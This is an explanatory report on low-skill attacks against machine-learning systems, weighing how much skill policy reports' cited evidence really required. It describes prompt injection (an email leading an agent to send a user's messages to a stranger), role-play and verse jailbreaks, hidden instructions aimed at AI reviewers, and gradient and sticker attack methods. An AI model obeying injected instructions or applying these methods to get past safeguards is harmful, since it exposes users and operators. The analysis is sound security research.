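# Low-skill attacks on machine-learning systems: what the evidence shows

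## What counts as a low-skill attack on a machine-learning system?

A low-skill attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make the system err, break its rules or reveal information using methods that require no expertise in machine learning. Examples include holding a printed photograph of someone else up to a face-recognition camera, and copying a trick from a web forum into a chatbot to get an answer it normally refuses to give. Policy researchers cite such cases when they warn that civilian and military AI is insecure. How strongly these cases support that warning depends on what the attacker needed to know and what resources the attack required, which may include access, money and more than one attempt.

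### How a model learns, and what people do with it

Machine learning is a way of producing software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The software it produces is called a model. Most current models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, uses face recognition as an example. Developers train the model by showing it pictures of faces, measuring how often it matches two pictures of the same person, adjusting the weights and measuring again. After training, people use the model on new inputs, usually as one part of a larger system.

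*Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers (Lohn, 2020), points out that models learn unwanted patterns along with wanted ones during training. A model can be right about almost every ordinary picture and still depend on details that no person would look at. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives this dependence as a possible reason why tiny changes to a picture can make a model get it wrong.

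Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. In Rescorla's example, the most likely word after "four score and seven" is "years". Developers then train the model further on sample conversations to turn it into a chatbot and to make it refuse certain requests.

An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use, such as a calendar, a browser or a command line. If a user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob, a wrapper program passes the request to the model with a list of tools. The model outputs the name of the tool that checks calendars. The wrapper runs that tool and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the name of the tool that sends invitations. The user may see only the final reply.

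### The kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues limit the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This excludes ordinary hacking, such as stealing the password to the server on which a model runs, and the use of AI against other targets, such as having a chatbot draft a fraudulent email. One incident can involve both an attack on a model and the use of AI against another target. For example, a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software has attacked the chatbot, and using that software against somebody's computer is a separate attack.

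Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of ID.me, an identity service, in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Academic work on evasion has concentrated on more refined inputs called adversarial examples, which the attacker alters by calculation, often too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to mislead a vision model, that the attacker places in a scene. But much of Vassilev and colleagues' account of evasion outside the laboratory concerns wigs, masks and pictures of other people.

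Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data. Lohn describes a way to do it without breaking into anything. An attacker who wants to get malicious software past a machine-learning antivirus program first distributes harmless code that resembles the malware. The antivirus model may learn that such code is safe, and the attacker then releases the harmful version.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if the attacker places it in something the model will read. In Rescorla's example of indirect injection, a user asks an agent only for a summary, but an email causes the agent to send the user's messages to a stranger.

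A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A common method is role-play, in which the user asks the chatbot to speak as a character without those restrictions. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection overlap, since one typed message can bypass both the developer's training and the instructions of the company that runs the application.

Theft of information covers attempts to learn what a model's owner meant to keep private. In an everyday case, a user gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and test set. Membership inference and model extraction take more work. In membership inference, an attacker checks how confident a medical model is about a particular patient, because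 unusually high confidence suggests that the patient's records were in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker records enough inputs and outputs to build a near copy of the model.

### Four levels of skill

Attackers' skill falls roughly into four levels, and "low-skill" means level 0 or 1.

- Level 0 takes only everyday objects, actions or words. The wigs belong here.
- Level 1 is repeating a published recipe or tool. Somebody finds a ready-made role-play script for a chatbot and pastes it in, with no idea why it works.
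- Level 2 is running and adapting public attack code. Lohn's own demonstration fits here. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, a "castle" with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a viewer would hardly notice, the label was "triceratops", at 99.9%.
- Level 3 is devising a new attack with expert knowledge. In 2013 two research groups independently found how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks from the network's own gradients, which show how each small change to the input moves the output.

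Lohn presents the triceratops as proof of how easy such attacks are. The team made many versions in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second on free processor time. That is easy for a programmer, but a person who cannot program could not have written the code, so the demonstration is little evidence of what unskilled attackers can do.

How an attack looks is a poor guide to its level. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign, and printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition. Both look like pranks, but researchers computed the patterns. Only a person who prints a finished pattern and uses it on the same kind of target is working at level 1.

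Other branches of security have graded attackers for years. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies face and fingerprint checks under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). These define a Level A attack as one that a layman can prepare within a day using standard equipment, such as a photograph from social media shown on a phone. A Level B attack, such as one using a paper mask, takes proficiency and up to a week to prepare. A Level C attack takes experts and specialised materials such as silicone. An attack moves up a level if even one of its requirements is higher.

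The FIDO Alliance expects its ratings to shift as know-how spreads. For example, animating a face from a single photograph with a cheap, readily available tool is Level A, while video from more sophisticated deepfake tools is Level C. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 in attacks on AI is probably shifting in the same way. Rescorla notes that language models can already write programs from a plain description, so they should be able to write 20 lines of attack code.

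An attack can still require expertise after it has been published. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts the ability to carry out a newly published attack from a research paper as a mark of an expert. A proficient attacker needs a procedure that spells out every adjustment. By that standard, an attack on a model reaches level 1 when somebody releases a working tool or a text to copy, which may be well after the paper appears.

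### What an attacker needs besides skill

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what knowledge, access and resources they have, and what their goal is. It separates several factors that the word "easy" combines.

Getting access is often the hard part of an attack. Vassilev and colleagues list attackers' capabilities separately from their knowledge. These capabilities include querying a model, altering its training data, changing the model itself, and controlling a document or web page that it will read. An indirect prompt injection can be a plainly worded sentence, but the attacker has to put it where the agent will find it.

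The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Lohn's attack was white-box because the team had an exact copy of the classifier. The doctored photograph would have a good chance of fooling other classifiers too, an effect called transfer, but making them answer "triceratops" specifically would be harder.

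In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer from the R Street Institute, Fatima considers black-box attacks the more relevant kind because outsiders seldom get full access to a commercial model. That is fair for models that stay on a company's servers, but it is less reassuring once developers publish the weights of other capable models, since an attacker can develop an attack on one of those and try it on the closed system. Black-box attacks also vary in the skill they require. The wig wearer knew nothing about the model, but some black-box methods estimate a model's gradients from hundreds of queries, and designing them takes expertise.

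Money matters less in attacks on machine-learning systems than in attacks on hardware. ENISA's guidance classes smartcard-attack equipment priced above €200,000 as "bespoke", whereas an attack on a machine-learning system may need only a photograph or a typed sentence, which costs almost nothing. The number of attempts can matter more than the attacker's skill.

### Finding an attack, repeating it and doing harm

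ENISA scores the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it, and assumes that a different person repeats it using a script the finder wrote. An attack that took an expert more than a month to find, and that a layman can repeat in under an hour, scores ten points for time and expertise in the finding phase and none in the repeating phase. ENISA adds the two scores together, but the repeating score is more useful than the sum for judging low-skill attacks, because everyone after the discoverer only has to repeat the attack. ENISA also acknowledges that free sharing of attack methods is a worst-case assumption, because criminals who profit from a method have reason to keep it from their rivals.

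Causing real harm takes further work, and many demonstrations stop short of it. Lohn gives the example of a sticker that makes a car read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Placing the sticker is easy, but a crash also requires the car to drive into a busy junction, and it may stop anyway because its laser detects crossing traffic or its map shows an intersection. Similarly, an attacker who takes a week to extract the key from a stolen smartcard gains nothing if the issuer disables lost cards within days.

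ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. This count is good evidence that people try such attacks, but it doesn't measure how many succeeded.

### When repetition replaces skill

Suppose that one try succeeds with probability p, and that tries are independent, meaning that the result of one leaves the odds of the next unchanged. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

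1 − (1 − p)^k

If tries are independent, a clumsy trick that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and about a 95% chance in 300. Someone who uses a program to repeat it 100 times therefore succeeds as often as an expert whose trick works 63% of the time on the first try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that most safety tests understate the risk because they allow only one try or a few. They found that simple variations of the text did worse than a rival method on a single try against the language model GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

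Measured results climb more slowly than the formula. The security firm Gray Swan tested prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. Independent tries at 4.7% would give about 38% and 99%. (The benchmark used "very strong" attacks, so the figures bear on how success grows with tries and not on what an amateur achieves.)

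One likely reason for the gap is that p differs from case to case. If half of all requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is 1%, but a hundred tries succeed on only 43% of requests instead of 63%. Feng and colleagues build this into their model by giving every request its own p, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that succeed within N tries is then about

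1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the attack, the model and the set of requests. A low α means that many requests are nearly immune. In the cases they studied α was often below 1, so that doubling the tries leaves more than half of the remaining requests unbroken. From 100 tries per request they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

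Tries also have to differ from one another. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time it receives an identical image file. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), variation can come from the attacker changing the input or from randomness in the target or its defences. Many chatbots respond differently to the same message, but this depends on their settings. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that its own repeated tries were not different enough, and reran the whole experiment with the target's randomness turned up.

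Repeating an attack helps only if it has some chance of succeeding. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, one prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a setting where the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on one try and 78.6% by the 200th. Even 200 failures do not prove that an attack can never succeed, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt. A success rate also applies only to a particular attack on a particular target. After an AI assistant had withstood 6,000 attempts, the software developer Willison (2026) warned that this did not guarantee it would withstand a more sophisticated approach.

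Defenders can limit or penalize failed attempts. The FIDO Alliance requires limits on how often a user may attempt a check, and chatbot operators can ban accounts. If a device locks after five failures, a trick with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the device locks.

Some attackers need to succeed every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if all k tries work. If each try independently works with probability p, all k work with probability p^k. When p is 50%, a person pasting jailbreaks into a chatbot at home, who needs only one to work, has a 94% chance of success within four tries. An intruder who must pass four cameras unrecognised, with an even and independent chance at each, has a 6% chance of passing all four.

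## What do policy reports claim, and what evidence do they cite?

Five policy reports from 2019 to 2026 warn that AI systems are open to attack. They are right that attacks are possible, but they differ on how much skill an attack takes. Most of their evidence comes from researchers testing their own attacks, and much less of it concerns unskilled people attacking systems in use.

### Electrical tape and one-click tools

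*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, opens with a hypothetical terrorist who needs only electrical tape and good walking shoes. In this scenario, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make self-driving cars treat the sign as a green light. At one quiet junction this would cause an accident, while $1.50 worth of tape at the biggest junctions of major cities would cripple the transport system.

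The $1.50 does not include the work of finding out where to put the tape. Comiter's technical chapter describes "carefully chosen" pieces that exploit a weakness in what a model has learned, so somebody has to study that model or a similar one first. The scenario also assumes that the same tape fools most cars. Yet Comiter notes that self-driving car companies mostly build their own AI systems, which limits how far a single attack can spread. If so, the terrorist might cause a crash in one make of car but would struggle to paralyse a city.

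Comiter is more careful when explaining how attackers produce altered inputs, which depends on what they can access. An attacker with a copy of the model can use textbook optimisation methods and free software. An attacker with only the training data can train a substitute model and attack that. An attacker without the training data can collect similar data. For example, a country that wants to fool an enemy's aircraft-recognition system can record the radar signatures of its own aircraft, without stealing anything. An attacker who can see only the model's answers can use those to craft the input. An attacker with no information at all can upload random variations until one gets through. Somebody without technical skills could use only this last method unaided, and Comiter cites no case of it working.

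Comiter expected readers to object that attacks on AI take too much expertise, and answered with the example of deepfakes. The technique behind these fake videos came from advanced research, but amateurs used it widely once somebody packaged it as an app for home computers. Programmers could already download tools for attacking AI, such as the free CleverHans library. Comiter called turning these into a one-click program "a weekend project", and concluded that attacks would soon be within reach of states, individuals and "everyone in between".

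The comparison with deepfakes is good evidence that packaging can turn an expert's method into a level 1 method, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on AI. Someone making a deepfake can see whether the video looks right and doesn't have to get it past any particular model. An attack tool has to work against a specific system, whose answers the user may never see. Comiter's most plausible example is an app that avoids this problem by connecting to an online content filter and returning a version of a picture that the filter misses. Using it would be a low-skill attack, but in 2019 the app was a prediction, and Comiter names nobody who had built one.

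Comiter also cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to detect a human in the road. No attacker was involved, so the crash shows that such errors can kill but gives little evidence of how easily someone could cause one on purpose.

### The Healy Hall demonstration

Lohn had more direct evidence that attacks require few resources, because the team at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) carried one out. The attack made the image classifier MobileNetV2 label a photograph of Healy Hall "triceratops" instead of "castle". The classifier's next guesses for the original photograph were "palace" at 3.17% and "monastery" at 2.4%. Lohn considers "castle" a good guess, since the classifier had no label for a university.

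The team then used a published method called projected gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a wrong answer, here "triceratops", and defines a number L that falls as the model becomes more confident in that answer.
2. The program calculates the gradient of L, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower L.
3. It moves every pixel a small step, η, in the direction that lowers L.
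4. If a pixel has moved further than a set limit, ε, from its original value, the program pulls it back to the limit. It then returns to step 2.

In symbols, with x for the current picture, each round replaces x with

clip(x − η × sign(∇L(x)))

where "clip" stands for step 4. A small ε keeps the picture looking the same to a person. For the altered picture, the model's next guesses after "triceratops" were "barrow" and "sundial" at 0.005% each, and "castle" had dropped out of the top three.

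According to Lohn, other models and methods would have worked just as well. The demonstration shows that a programmer with an exact copy of an image classifier can easily make it give a chosen wrong answer. Twenty lines of code were enough because free software libraries do the calculus and someone else had already trained the classifier. Lohn points out that the attack skipped training, the hard part of machine learning. Someone who had a chatbot write the code would still need a copy of the target or a good substitute.

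Lohn compares having the copy to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. The comparison fits the team's access, but real camouflage also has to work through a camera. The team fed the altered picture to the classifier as a file, and Lohn does not report printing and photographing it. As Comiter notes, a camera can destroy fine detail, so attacks on physical objects may need larger and coarser patterns.

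Lohn says that writing the attack is only part of an operation, and that the difficulty of getting it to a victim and causing the intended harm varies. But in the primer's conclusion, Lohn omits this qualification and calls the vulnerabilities "easy to exploit". Lohn also calls the sticker attack on stop signs "easy to perform" and explains why it might not cause a crash, but doesn't mention the work of designing the sticker.

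Lohn also cites evidence that attacks can be small. Changing one training example can sometimes harm a model, and a few hundred or a few thousand queries can be enough to work out how a model works. These figures matter to defenders because small changes are hard to spot. But they are a poor measure of skill, since an attacker may need expertise to know which example to change or what to ask.

### Who had actually attacked these systems?

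*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, part of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), states that "the threat is not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. The commission did not say that unskilled people could carry out these attacks. It recommended that government agencies share teams of testers who would try to break AI systems, because people with the necessary expertise were scarce. That scarcity fits poorly with the idea that anyone can attack these systems, although an attacker needs to find only one of the many weaknesses a tester has to look for.

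NSCAI also cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations said they had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is small, but the result is some evidence that organisations were unprepared. It doesn't show how often anyone attacked their systems.

The commission cited a list of case studies kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, to show that companies and researchers had documented attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), published two years later, came out of a July 2022 workshop that CSET and Stanford held for security staff, academics, lawyers and officials. It reported that MITRE listed 15 attacks by September 2022, and that only one, the poisoning of the Microsoft chatbot Tay, resembled an attack in the wild of a type that academics in the field study.

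Other records showed similar results. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had four entries marked as deliberate or expected. Only one was clearly a malicious attack on an AI system, in which someone poisoned image-search results. The others were a stock-market crash that may not have been intentional, a blockchain security failure and a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes. The US government's National Vulnerability Database had one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model. Musser and colleagues concluded that attacks on deep learning (machine learning that uses large neural networks) had "mostly occurred in research settings", with some evidence that real hackers had also carried them out.

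These counts are probably too low. Musser and colleagues call MITRE's list a likely "severe undercount", because organisations may not want to publicise attacks on their systems. Many security teams also lack the expertise to notice an attack on a model, and some companies may prefer not to look for one.

The count may also leave out the simplest attacks. The paper looked for incidents that matched the types academics study, and it acknowledges that an attack can be hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. People had also been trying for decades to get past spam filters, which often used older kinds of machine learning. Crude attempts to fool AI systems could therefore be common even if few attacks on neural networks have been documented.

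OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the workshop, and users soon began working together on messages that made the chatbot ignore its safety rules. Musser and colleagues mention this in an endnote as a sign that real attacks might not resemble the sophisticated methods in research papers. Their source is a blog post about one popular jailbreak.

They also say that much of the research assumes unrealistic threats, for example that an attacker can alter individual pixels of the picture a system receives. The Healy Hall demonstration relies on this assumption. Lohn helped organise the workshop and co-wrote a RAND study of such attacks on military systems, so the criticism comes partly from someone who had helped publicise the problem.

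*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that many academic attacks may fail in real-world conditions and that ordinary hacking of the AI part of a system is often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. But this applies only to attackers who already have "cyber access", and getting into a protected network can take considerable skill. The argument gives companies a good reason to secure their servers before defending against altered images. It is less relevant to a public chatbot, which anyone can reach by typing.

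### Attacks in plain language

By July 2026, the simplest attacks in these reports used written prompts rather than altered pictures. Rescorla writes in a working draft that jailbreaks can be "surprisingly simple", and gives two examples from research, neither of which requires code or a copy of the model. Bisconti and colleagues jailbroke various language models by rewriting forbidden requests as verse. Kang and colleagues got a model to write a fraudulent email by presenting it as part of a novel and building up to the request over three messages.

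Researchers' experiments with chatbot jailbreaks are better evidence about what amateurs can do than experiments with images are. A pattern that works on an image file may fail when printed, stuck to a sign and viewed from a moving car in the rain. A typed message reaches the chatbot unchanged, whether a researcher or an amateur wrote it. The main uncertainty is whether a published method still works, since, as Rescorla notes, developers keep improving their defences while researchers keep finding new jailbreaks.

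Rescorla reports that versions of open-weight models without safety training are already widely available. Once someone skilled has removed a model's restrictions, others can download the result and don't need a jailbreak. The smallest models run on an ordinary laptop, but the most capable need expensive hardware. Rescorla therefore expects well-funded attackers to be able to misuse such models even without AI expertise.

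Most of Rescorla's examples of prompt injection are demonstrations in which security companies planted instructions that took control of commercial AI browsers or Google's workplace assistant. In one example from real use, Lin found in 2025 that 18 research papers on a preprint site contained hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to be positive. The trick takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the papers' authors stood to gain from it. Rescorla says it is unclear how well these attempts worked, though separate experiments suggest they could.

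Rescorla also finds data poisoning striking, because one experiment succeeded with only 250 planted examples. Like Lohn's single training example, this figure shows that an attack may need little material, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to write the right material and get a developer to train on it.

The evidence on physical objects had changed less. For attacks that work in front of a camera, Rescorla cites glasses that fool face recognition and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle. Comiter had cited the same two experiments seven years earlier.

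### Where the footnotes lead

The table below lists twelve claims the five reports make about what attackers can do, and shows who carried out the attacks in the evidence cited for each.

| Report | Claim | Evidence cited | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter | Tape makes a stop sign look like a green light to a car | Paper on road-sign recognition | Researchers, using real signs |
| Comiter | Patterned glasses defeat face recognition | Papers on face-recognition models | Researchers, in a laboratory |
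| Comiter | People with no technical background will be able to attack AI | News stories and software pages, mainly about deepfakes | Amateurs, but not against AI systems |
| Lohn | A sticker on the road can make a Tesla swerve | Report by the Chinese company Tencent | Professional security researchers, on a real car |
| Lohn | Changing one training example can harm a model | Paper on linear classifiers, a simple kind of model | Researchers, in a laboratory |
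| Lohn | A few hundred or thousand queries can reveal how a model works | Paper on online prediction services | Researchers, on commercial services |
| NSCAI | Companies and researchers have documented attacks | MITRE's list of case studies | Mostly researchers, judging by the 2022 count |
| Musser and colleagues | Hackers have exploited deep-learning systems | MITRE's list, Senate testimony and a blog post | A mixture, including ordinary chatbot users |
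| Rescorla | Verse can jailbreak a chatbot | Research paper | Researchers, on existing models |
| Rescorla | Planted text can make an agent misuse its tools | Security companies' reports | Researchers, on commercial products |
| Rescorla | Authors have hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers | Study of papers on a preprint site | The papers' authors, in the wild |
| Rescorla | Russia publishes propaganda for models to learn from | Reports by two monitoring groups | A pro-Russian network, in the wild |

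In the evidence cited for seven of the twelve claims, the attackers were researchers. Only the last two claims rest entirely on attacks by people acting for their own ends, and one of those two concerns a large propaganda operation.

Some research results also changed when policy reports repeated them. For the green light, Comiter cites a 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues. Lohn cites an earlier version of the same work, but describes a stop sign that a car reads as a 45 mph speed limit. The speed limit is more likely to be the actual result, because the experiment tested recognition of road signs, not traffic lights.

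Comiter and Lohn also draw different lessons from a 2016 paper on transfer by Liu and colleagues. Comiter cites it to show that an attack built on a substitute model is "easily transferable" to the real target, while Lohn cites it to show that a particular wrong answer is harder to force. Both can be true, but the tape scenario requires a particular wrong answer, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a "give way" sign may still slow down.

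The patterned glasses are a more worrying case, because someone who relied on them could be arrested if they didn't work. Comiter suggests that Uighurs in Xinjiang could use them to avoid Chinese state surveillance, and describes them as "universally successful" at degrading the best face-recognition systems. The footnote cites a paper on face-recognition models, and Comiter cites no test on the cameras that the Chinese police use.

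None of Lohn's 25 endnotes cites a report of a malicious attack on a machine-learning system. The closest example to an unskilled attack is a tweet from June 2020, which said that people should not "give oxygen" to an idea about AI that comes up "with great frequency". Twitter's software labelled it as possible misinformation about COVID-19, presumably because false claims about the disease and 5G phone masts also used the words "oxygen" and "frequency". The tweet reads like a deliberate joke, and if it was, its writer fooled a deployed AI system with one ordinary sentence. Lohn presents it only as an example of the software's shortcomings.

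## How have cameras, face recognition and self-driving cars been fooled by simple means?

People have fooled cameras and the software behind them with stickers, tape, handwritten words, traffic cones and wigs. Some of these tricks took experts months to find, while others required no knowledge of machine learning. Stickers that fooled research models mostly failed against cars on the market, but cones and wigs fooled systems in public use.

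### Why a small change can mislead a model

An image classifier scores each of its possible labels and returns the one with the highest score. The scores can depend on details that a person would ignore, so a pattern that was rare or absent in training can raise the score of a wrong label.

Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI SECURITY*, describe an experiment that changed only the hue and saturation of pictures. A record-holding model got 94% of them wrong, and labelled one bird as an aeroplane, a dog or a frog depending on its colour, where a person would just see an oddly coloured bird. In another experiment, researchers computed an abstract pattern to maximise a model's score for "penguin", and the model was 99% confident that the pattern was one. A model's high confidence is therefore weak evidence that it has labelled a strange input correctly.

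### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the stop-sign stickers that Comiter and Lohn cite. The team built two road-sign classifiers and had full access to both. It first computed a change to the whole sign, using a method that concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive. It then confined the change to sticker-sized areas in those places, and searched for the change δ that minimised

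λ × size(M·δ) + P + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is the mask that keeps the change inside the sticker areas, λ sets how much the size of the change counts, and P is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each xᵢ is a picture of a stop sign from a different distance or angle or in different light, and Tᵢ adjusts the stickers to fit that view. J falls as the classifier f gives a higher probability to the wrong label y*, here a 45 mph speed limit. Averaging over many views helps the stickers work from more than one position.

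Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier report a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away, with confidence ranging from 37% to 79%. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked from 10 of the 15. The team also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the first set of stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A similar design made the second classifier misread the sign as a speed limit from 12 of 15 positions and in 87.5% of frames, though those frames came from only two recordings.

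The team cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With a rougher automatic crop, the stickers produced the chosen wrong answer about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, using a model called a detector, and the experiment left out that step. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which used data from Eykholt's team, reported that such signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) mentions a more practical limit: the attacker has to alter every sign separately.

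### Do the stickers work on cars on sale?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt's, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The stickers were meant to stop each car's sign-reading system from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it computed the stickers on two public models and relied on them also working on the cars. It tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, driving each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

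The stickers failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against stop-sign detection on the same car model. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Each combination was run only three times. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results cover a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, which seems high because they count whole brands after testing one model from each. Even so, this is much better evidence about real cars than the earlier papers had.

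Repeating the attacks also took expertise. None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods with advice from those teams. That puts the attacks well above level 1 by ENISA's standard.

One reason for the failures may be that some cars remember signs. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, stickers have to work every time the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, stickers that work 90% of the time at each chance hide it throughout with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each chance fools the car at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about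 65%. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to published attacks, the success rates of some fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a traffic sign projected from a drone made a commercial driver-assistance device issue a false notification. The attacker needs a drone and a projector, but no copy of the device's model.

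### Tape and road stickers on Teslas

The two best-known attacks on Teslas used cheap materials, but both took long technical projects to develop. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes how the Chinese lab first broke into the car's driving computer, which let it feed in altered images and read the lane detector's output. The lab could hide a lane marking from the detector only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and it concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust.

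The lab then did the opposite and made the software detect a lane that wasn't there. Three tiny squares in a picture were enough for it to report a lane with high confidence. On the road, the lab stuck a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and a Tesla in Autosteer mode followed them towards the lane for oncoming traffic. Anyone could lay the same stickers, but they would have to know where to put them. The test used 2018 software, and the report doesn't state how many times the lab ran it.

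The summary that Tencent Keen Security Lab published in 2019 includes Tesla's replies. Tesla said that the lane test was not a real-world concern because drivers can always take over, but that argument holds only if the driver is paying attention. Tesla also said that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research.

A year later the security company McAfee used a two-inch strip of black electrical tape to make two 2016 Teslas misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The attack came out of 18 months of research, though the strip resembles the terrorist's tape in Comiter's scenario. The team first computed stickers that fooled its own webcam classifier, then found that they also fooled the Tesla's camera, supplied by the company Mobileye. It then removed stickers one at a time until only the strip was left, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

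Finding the strip this way was level 3 work, but copying it is level 1. An amateur might have guessed it, since making a 3 look more like an 8 is an obvious idea. But the guess would have been useless without knowing which cars acted on speed signs. McAfee had to search owners' forums and release notes to learn that cruise control could take its speed from the sign, apparently only when the driver first switched it on by double-tapping the lever. In the test, the car began to accelerate, and the tester braked well before it reached 85.

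The attack was also soon outdated. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016 and that its latest cars apparently did not depend on reading traffic signs. According to Arkansas Online, Mobileye said self-driving cars would also use mapping and other data. McAfee described the work as "highly academic".

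### Why patterned clothing fails on the street

Researchers have also printed computed patterns on clothes. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a sweater with multicoloured swirls that makes an object detector miss the person wearing it. They add that the sweater works only in controlled settings and is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

In a demonstration, the designer knows which detector the pattern has to beat and can choose a camera position and lighting that show it clearly. On the street, the cloth folds, an arm or a bag covers part of it, distance blurs the detail, and the camera may run a different model. As with hidden signs, the attack has to work in frame after frame, while the camera's operator may need only one good picture.

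A sweater also leaves the face uncovered. A pattern that stops one model from detecting a person may not affect another model that looks for faces and compares them with a database. Shoppers can easily confuse avoiding person detection with avoiding face recognition.

In August 2026, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that many companies were making clothes meant to confuse face recognition, and worried that these were mostly "security theater". A critic in a news story he quotes said that "none of these products are tried and tested". Schneier adds that even a tested pattern could stop working when the operator updates the software. This is informed opinion, not a measured failure rate, but sellers who promise protection ought to provide tests, and buyers have little reason to rely on the clothes without them.

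Make-up takes less preparation. In 2021 the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, held a workshop called "Drag Vs AI" in which people painted their faces to fool a face-recognition system. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, ordinary make-up makes little difference to such systems, but exaggerated make-up can cause a wrong match. This attack is level 0, but the make-up makes the wearer very noticeable to people.

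### Handwritten labels

In 2021 OpenAI found that a written word could change how its vision model CLIP classified an object. OpenAI had trained CLIP on pictures paired with text, and some of the model's internal units responded both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI wrote that photographs of handwritten text often fooled the model, so the attack needed only pen and paper.

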